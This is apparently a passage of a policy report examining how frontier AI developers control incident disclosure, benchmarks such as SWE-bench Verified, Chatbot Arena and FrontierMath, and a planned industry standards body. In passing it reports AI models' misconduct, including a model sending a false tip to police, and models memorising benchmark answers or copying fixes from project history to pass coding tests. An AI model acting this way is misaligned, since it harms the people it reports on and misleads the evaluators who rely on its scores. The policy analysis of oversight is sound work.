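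Anthropic also had the convenience of deciding which records to search, which cases to group together and how severe each one was. For weeks its July account was the only one available, and it was wrong on a point that mattered to how people judged the models. Anthropic now plans to publish reports regularly, using its own criteria for what to report and when. It has much of this control because it knows more, since nobody else could have searched those records or rerun the models from the middle of an attack, but that doesn't explain why it should also decide how serious a false tip to the police was.

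UK AISI came closest to providing an outside check. It had its own logs, access to the model and researchers who could reproduce the behaviour. Its findings supported Anthropic's September interpretation over the July one. Few other bodies could have done this, and UK AISI had the evidence only because the model had misbehaved on its systems.

Voluntary disclosure also puts thorough companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic searched 481 million records and, by disclosing the results, gave journalists, regulators and rivals a list of its models' misconduct. A developer that never searches for misconduct has nothing to disclose, so it will appear to have safer models in a count of published incidents.

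## Benchmarks built, funded or favoured by the developers they measure

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, whereas a count of incidents depends on how hard each company looks for them. A benchmark can also become a norm without a vote. A developer reports its score when it releases a model, and customers and journalists look for the same score from its rivals. A rival that leaves it out may seem to be hiding a bad result. Outside evaluators and governments then adopt the test because it lets them compare new models with old ones. The first developer has in effect moved first in the coordination game, and ignoring its choice puts the others at a disadvantage.

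### SWE-bench Verified

Researchers based mainly at Princeton University published SWE-bench in 2023. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it stood before a programmer dealt with it, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the problem is gone, and others that the fix has not broken anything else.

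OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its safety framework, to help judge whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. One required the model to produce a warning message word for word, although the task never mentioned a warning. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks. Three developers checked each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. This eliminated 68 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest in August 2024.

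The best score for OpenAI's own GPT-4o rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI published the software developers' judgements so that others could check them. OpenAI and the original benchmark's creators also built new software for running the benchmark, which gave testers a common way to mark answers.

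SWE-bench Verified soon became a standard item in announcements of new models. Princeton HAL, a university evaluator, adopted it (*SWE-bench Verified*), and CAISI used it in 2025 to compare the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with American ones. But the developers scored their own models and did not all use the same tasks. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, reports in its own *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model that scored 75 percent on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 72 to 76 percent on all 500. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a new run by the benchmark's maintainers because the results did not come from the developers themselves.

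On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task, so it rejected working solutions that used another name.

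The second reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI had warned of this risk in 2024 because the tasks came from public websites.

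OpenAI had a competitive reason to drop the benchmark, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the top score of 80.9 percent. But the evidence also cast doubt on OpenAI's own results. The problem became more obvious that June, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 was listed with a score of 95.5 percent (R&D World, 2026). To score that high, Mythos 5 must have passed about 60 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI called faulty. Either it had memorised answers, it had guessed requirements that the tasks did not state, or OpenAI had judged some of the tasks too harshly.

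The same table has no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic was still reporting SWE-bench Verified four months after OpenAI had asked everyone to stop. OpenAI had done a great deal to establish the benchmark as a norm, but could not end its use alone.

### What replaced it

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta holds a large stake. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. A human-supervised automated review marked 200 tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers marked 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

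OpenAI was again behind when it objected to SWE-Bench Pro, with GPT-5.5 scoring 58.6 percent and Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring 80.3 percent. This time, however, an outside evaluator had already dropped the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, removed it from its coding index in mid-June. Some models had been copying the correct fix from a project's history instead of solving the task.

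Artificial Analysis replaced it with DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's agent running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Anthropic still held first place with Fable 5, at 77. A developer that can influence the choice of tests can therefore gain several places without improving its model.

By September OpenAI was reporting results on DeepSWE and another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, for its new GPT-6 Astra (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic had reported results on FrontierCode, a test from the coding company Cognition, according to The Decoder. The SWE-bench team had also released two new benchmarks, CodeClash and ProgramBench, which are listed on its website. Other companies and academics were doing much of the test writing, but each developer still chose which scores to announce.

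### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. A statistical formula turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 contests themselves to look for unreleased models that developers were testing under aliases. From January to March 2025 they found 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta's versions appeared shortly before it released Llama 4.

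Developers did not have to release every version they tested, so they could keep the best one and leave the other scores unpublished. This raises the published score even when the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck and the highest of several is on average higher than a single one. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

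Developers also received the questions visitors asked their models. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8 percent, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit laboratories that included Stanford and Princeton.

To estimate how much such data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with the same rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the Arena. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent for the copy trained without Arena data to 49.9 percent for the copy that got 70 percent of its training data from the Arena. Scores on a general test of knowledge fell slightly, so the model had become better at Arena questions without improving overall.

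The leaderboard's operator disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test privately | A few preferred developers | Any developer, if there was capacity |
| Gain from choosing the best version | 50 to 100 points in simulations | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then shrinking |
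| The same model entered twice | Different scores and ranks | Difference within the margin of error |
| Training on Arena data | More than doubled the win rate | ArenaHard uses an AI judge, not human votes |
| Open models' share | 29.7% open-weight, 8.9% fully open-source | 40.9% in total |

The two sides nearly agree on the last row, since the paper's two figures add up to 38.6 percent. LMArena was right that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. But LMArena's point about the margin of error does not answer the objection, because a developer that publishes only its highest score takes advantage of that error. Willison complained that the Arena's first reply had not addressed this problem.

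LMArena promised to state openly that every developer could test several versions, and to mark retired models clearly. If more than 10 models had been in private testing at once, it would label scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. These plans did not include the paper's first recommendation, to publish every private score.

The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. OpenAI's large share of the data therefore probably owed little to private tests. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to please visitors, so developers with good models also received more data. Entering many versions does seem to raise a developer's score, but perhaps not by much once enough new votes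 arrive. A model that leads another by 11 points wins about 52 percent of their contests. The data may help more, though nobody in this dispute measured its effect with votes on the Arena itself.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them. Earlier models had solved at most about 2 percent. Epoch then added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, in the paper's fifth update by The Decoder's count. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Epoch had not told the mathematicians who was paying, and said that most of them expected the problems to stay private. Fortune (2025) reports that one of Epoch's leaders apologised.

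According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and answers, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to another developer.

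Epoch also needed permission to name its sponsor in public. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only before o3's release. Still, Epoch could have told the mathematicians from the start that an AI company was paying for their work, because the contract allowed it.

Access to the problems can help a developer even if it never trains a model on them. It can see which kinds of problem its models fail and choose the version that does best, while its rivals have to wait for Epoch's results. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. The set of 50 problems did not meet that demand, because OpenAI would still receive the questions.

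Epoch promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to publish those terms from the start. It also withheld more of the hardest problems, known as Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their answers, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved, at least once, five of the withheld problems (25 percent) and three of those OpenAI had (11 percent). The sample is very small, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's access raised the score.

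Secrecy also meant that few outsiders could look for mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch lists a FrontierMath data audit among its work with OpenAI that year, so the sponsor had some part in checking the benchmark as well as creating it. By September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, according to The Next Web (2026), a score that leaves little room to measure further progress.

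Epoch AI has since tried using unsolved problems in its benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the pilot of one such set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch AI also uses computer-checked proofs to test models on a public set of 68 problems that had no known solutions as of August 2026. No sponsor could have had the answers to those problems in advance, although published solutions will eventually enter training data.

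### Safety benchmarks

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Outsiders wrote several of the tests that recur in these cards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used BBQ, a test of social stereotypes from researchers at New York University. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all used virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit. Anthropic and xAI have also used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from Stanford. MASK, the honesty test in xAI's safety framework, came from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI.

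Developers can drop these tests or change how they run them from one model to the next. Rivals probably feel less pressure to match a safety score than a coding score, since fewer customers choose a model for its results on virology questions. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is a warning, so a company that leaves out such a score may look safer than one that reports it.

A safety test can quickly become outdated. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without the usual safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for the previous model. OpenAI was concerned that earlier exposure to the flaws might have affected the results, so it built a newer version of the test for its own use. This was a sensible precaution, but other developers cannot report scores on the new version,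 and outsiders cannot easily check it.

In October 2023 MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, formed a working group to write a shared safety benchmark. Its first members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and academics from Stanford, Chicago and Eindhoven. Peter Mattson of Google, who was also president of MLCommons, led the group with academics from Stanford and Eindhoven. The benchmark, AILuminate, appeared in December 2024. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and hate, and uses AI models to judge the answers. MLCommons keeps about half the prompts private so that developers cannot train on them.

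No developer could write AILuminate alone, but the companies it measures held many of the seats in the group that wrote it. As with JTC 21, the list of members doesn't show which company, if any, persuaded the others to accept a particular definition. All the grades except the top one, "Excellent", also depend on how existing models perform. A chatbot earns "Good" if it gives roughly as many unsafe answers as a pair of reference models, while "Excellent" requires a fixed low rate. Grading against other models is practical when nobody knows how safe a chatbot can be, but it allows a product to pass because it is about average.

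### Paying for hard tests

The strongest defence of the developers is that good tests are expensive. Epoch approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before OpenAI agreed to pay, and SWE-bench Verified required thousands of judgements by professional programmers. OpenAI also corrected faults in an academic benchmark that had made models look less capable than they were. This was a stricter choice for a safety framework, because higher scores brought OpenAI's own models closer to its risk threshold. The company later published evidence against two benchmarks it had recommended. This fits the view that heavy contributors gain influence because they know the most.

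Developers' expertise does not make them neutral about which tests to fund. A developer has more reason to pay for tests of mathematics and programming, where it expects to improve and customers want proof, than for a test that might show it should delay a release. The field can therefore end up measuring the abilities that companies sell accurately, and the behaviour that worries everyone else much less well.

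Outside money can correct some of this. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which should make Epoch less dependent on developers. Epoch still works with several of them, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Private test sets make it harder for models to memorise answers, but someone trustworthy has to hold the sets and keep checking them for errors.

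Governments can also write their own tests. In 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. But governments have interests too, and the US government has an interest in how American companies compare with a Chinese rival. Few other institutes have the staff to build so many tests. A small institute that follows the Network's advice to begin with public benchmarks will often start with tests that developers have already made popular.

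## The frontier developers' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly chosen benchmarks and described their own incidents separately, but they now plan to set some rules for this together. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Unlike FINRA, the new authority would not answer to a government agency.

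### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses people who work in the industry and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by member fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it.

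FINRA drafts new rules, and the SEC reviews them. The SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). An approved rule binds every member with the force of law. According to the Cato Institute (2026), self-regulators of this kind inspect firms, investigate possible violations, and discipline or even expel members. A firm that disagrees can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

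Thomas identifies three features that make the arrangement work: firms have to join, the industry pays, and a public agency can direct or veto what the organisation does. The agency's power also gives the industry a reason to keep writing rules. Without it, members would do best to write one set that satisfied the law and then stop. If the agency can impose its own rules, members would rather write the rules themselves.

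FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 industry members, and the public members cannot have a material business relationship with a firm that FINRA regulates. Even so, some critics think such organisations are accountable to nobody. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) mentions an earlier article in the same publication that called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state", although the 2026 article supports using the model for AI.

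### How the plan lost its regulator

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight of AI, and Google's plan used FINRA's structure. The idea became much better known on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay about it.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. Any model that passed the thresholds would count as a frontier model, whichever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Its developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceived people or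 tried to get around its safeguards.

Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its release in the United States. The body would write its first tests in consultation with the developers and later create its own private ones. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

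Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release and a single US-led system. Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

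That version then stalled. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest summary of The Information's reporting, the White House had drafted an executive order, but progress stopped after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true. The White House reportedly then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

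All three companies had published plans that included a regulator, so they didn't start out trying to avoid one. But they chose to go ahead without one when they could have waited for Congress or left the work to CAISI.

### What the companies have confirmed

Little of the plan is on the record. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. OpenAI also said the three were working on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately answer questions about it from Bloomberg, whose story appears in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

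All the more specific details, including the authority's name, its launch date and the decision to do without government oversight, come from The Information's unnamed sources. According to 李's summary, these sources said the authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary safety promises, and set the qualifications for independent auditors.

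The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but several members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complicated tests, and some wanted to add to its work. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year, so ten of them would use up CAISI's annual budget.

The group was also discussing candidates for the authority's chief executive, chair and similar posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not approached all of them,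 and some may no longer have been under consideration.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator above it | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Who takes part | All brokers, by law | Volunteers, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Funding | Member fees | Mostly industry | Unknown |
| Board | 12 public members, 10 from industry | Majority independent | Names under discussion |
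| Penalties | Discipline, up to expulsion | Eventually, no US release without a pass | Not set out |

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) is the source for the majority-independent board in the table. It also reports that Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year. By early December the three companies had not announced a launch.

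Without a public regulator, the authority could publish a test and ask its members to pass it, but a developer whose model failed could release the model anyway or leave the authority. Other members might complain, and some customers might care. A court could intervene only if the developer had made a legally enforceable promise, for instance by writing the authority's standards into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53.

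A regulator would also protect companies outside the group. The SEC can remove a FINRA rule that favours the firms that wrote it. Under the reported plan, a start-up that thought a test unfair could complain only to the authority, which its competitors would have founded.

### Promises to the White House

The US government has also been collecting voluntary promises. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government early access to their models. An earlier version allowed 90 days for the review and the final one 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In early August the White House invited companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to comment on a draft framework for testing the models. Outside researchers could not read the draft. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*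 (2026) reports that the White House had not told the public how companies would submit their models or what the testers would do with the results.

On 29 September, five days after the report about the authority, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, staff with enough power to oversee those controls, outside assessments, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised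 the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it would aim for an independent board committee to have met to review its compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

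These dates matter because the planned authority would decide, among other things, who is qualified to audit a developer. If it starts work in early 2027, the six companies will probably already have auditors under contract, working to minimum standards that each company wrote for itself. Three of those companies are not among the authority's founders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still gain an advantage by agreeing on the same audit terms in December and later presenting them as common practice, though there is no public evidence that they have agreed on any.

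### Objections from several directions

Some critics think the authority would do too little. Stan quotes Bill Gates, who said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had earlier founded an association called the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had worked with it told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. The Forum already works on safety standards, so the authority will have to show that it can do something the Forum can't. It could do this by testing models or certifying auditors, if the founders agree.

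Other critics fear that the body would go too far and restrict the wrong companies. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs limits, but objected that a few companies might write the rules for everyone and protect themselves in the process. Cohere competes with all three founders, so it has an interest in who writes the rules.

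Developers of open-weight models have a more specific worry, which is that they could face tests they did not help to write. The Information's sources expected the first assessments to leave out Meta and many open developers, but a more capable model could bring them in later. Some of the tests may suit closed models better. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw after release, as Hassabis's proposal would require for critical flaws, but a company that publishes the weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board for reasons like this. It is unclear whether the private plan keeps that idea.

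Thomas would give these companies less of a say than Hassabis would. In Thomas's design, companies that deploy open-weight models follow rules set by the public supervisor and take no part in the self-regulatory body. Foreign developers also have to comply without a vote. But he has the supervisor, not the members, decide which developers count as frontier developers, because established companies would want to draw the line to their own advantage.

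The American government has also been hostile, but on different grounds. In September, Trump called fears about AI a hoax. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

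Sacks is right that compliance has fixed costs, and a $5 million test would be a small expense for Google and a large one for a start-up. Anthropic also knows better than most companies how to meet requirements like these, since it already does much of the work. But other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. Officials could block its training runs too, and a waiting period would most hurt whichever developer is ahead. The charge of self-interest fits the private authority better than Amodei's law, because the authority's founders would write the rules and no public official could change them.

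Three bills in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, would put a public regulator in charge instead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the government might take the lead. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels, each with its own safeguards, much as the government already does for nuclear sites and dangerous organisms. Examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks. The main difference from SB 53 and the Seoul commitments is that a company would no longer set its own danger thresholds.

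Congress may not act soon. Bloomberg wrote in September that any AI bill had little chance of passing that year, though Lehane said that OpenAI would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through".

### The call for an international body

Under any of these plans, an authority founded by three American companies would leave most governments with no say. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories.

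The signatories wanted to require companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider creating a body to set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI passed agreed thresholds.

When the statement appeared, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed it. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, so without those two countries an international body could set standards but would have trouble inspecting the models they apply to. In November, the United Kingdom, France and Japan did sign the Paris Declaration, which asks for much less.

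The call and the private plan overlap a good deal, since both ask for testing before release, outside assessors and shared reporting of incidents. The call's signatories may therefore end up using the authority's tests, simply because those tests will be available. Hassabis hoped for something similar and wrote that an American effort would be a strong starting point for shared international standards.

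### Three founders, and which of them might lead

Nothing in the public record shows that one company dominates the plan. Google has contributed the most visible text, in its June paper and Hassabis's essay, and OpenAI credits Hassabis with the idea. But Thomas had suggested the same model earlier, and Treasury officials were working on a version, so someone would probably have proposed a FINRA for AI without Google. The plan has also lost the essay's most important condition, federal oversight, because the White House would not provide it, not because Google's rivals removed it. This shows how little a popular first draft can achieve when it depends on someone outside the group.

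Three rivals also have reasons to watch each other. Thomas expects members of a self-regulatory body to want their competitors examined, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. The effect will depend on the founders' voting rule, which they have not published. Under majority voting, any two could impose a test on the third. If all three must agree, each could block a test that would embarrass it, and the rules would probably stay close to what all three already do.

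One company could most easily take the lead in choosing the benchmarks that define a frontier model. If the authority uses a set of hacking tasks, a developer whose models are weak at hacking but strong at biology might escape assessment, while a rival with the opposite strengths would not. The company that proposes the first workable set of tests will know how its own models score on them. OpenAI probably has the most experience turning a test into a common standard, having done so with SWE-bench Verified.

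Anthropic may have the advantage on incident reporting because it already has its own method for finding and ranking incidents. The authority could easily base its first reporting rules on that method. Other developers would then have to sort their incidents into categories that Anthropic devised for its own.

Google could gain the most influence through money and staff. If fees rise with revenue, or if members lend engineers to the authority, the richest founder can supply more of both, and its withdrawal would leave the largest shortfall. Thomas suggests funding the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that it depends less on any one developer, and hiring permanent staff who answer to the board. Google would still pay a good part of the levy because it sells computing power, but it could not stop paying in response to an unfavorable test result.

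The authority might also take its ideas from people outside all three companies. If Barnes and Christiano became the scientific advisers, the founders might again work from METR's ideas, as they did in their safety frameworks. That would limit any one founder's influence, but it would also leave the work to the same small group of experts.

Joint control by the three founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, looks more likely than control by one. But it would be weaker than the browser makers' joint veto at the W3C, because Cohere or a Chinese developer could release a model without the authority's approval.

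That would change if large customers, insurers or governments began to ask for the authority's approval. Thomas recommends that the federal government buy AI only from developers that meet standards CAISI has approved, even before Congress passes a law. He notes that developers who take part early would gain a "first-mover advantage in setting norms likely to persist through formal recognition". The founders know more than anyone else about testing frontier models, and their first tests may well be good. But a later regulator would find it easier to adopt those tests than to write new ones, and the law would then require companies that had stayed out, or been kept out, to pass them.
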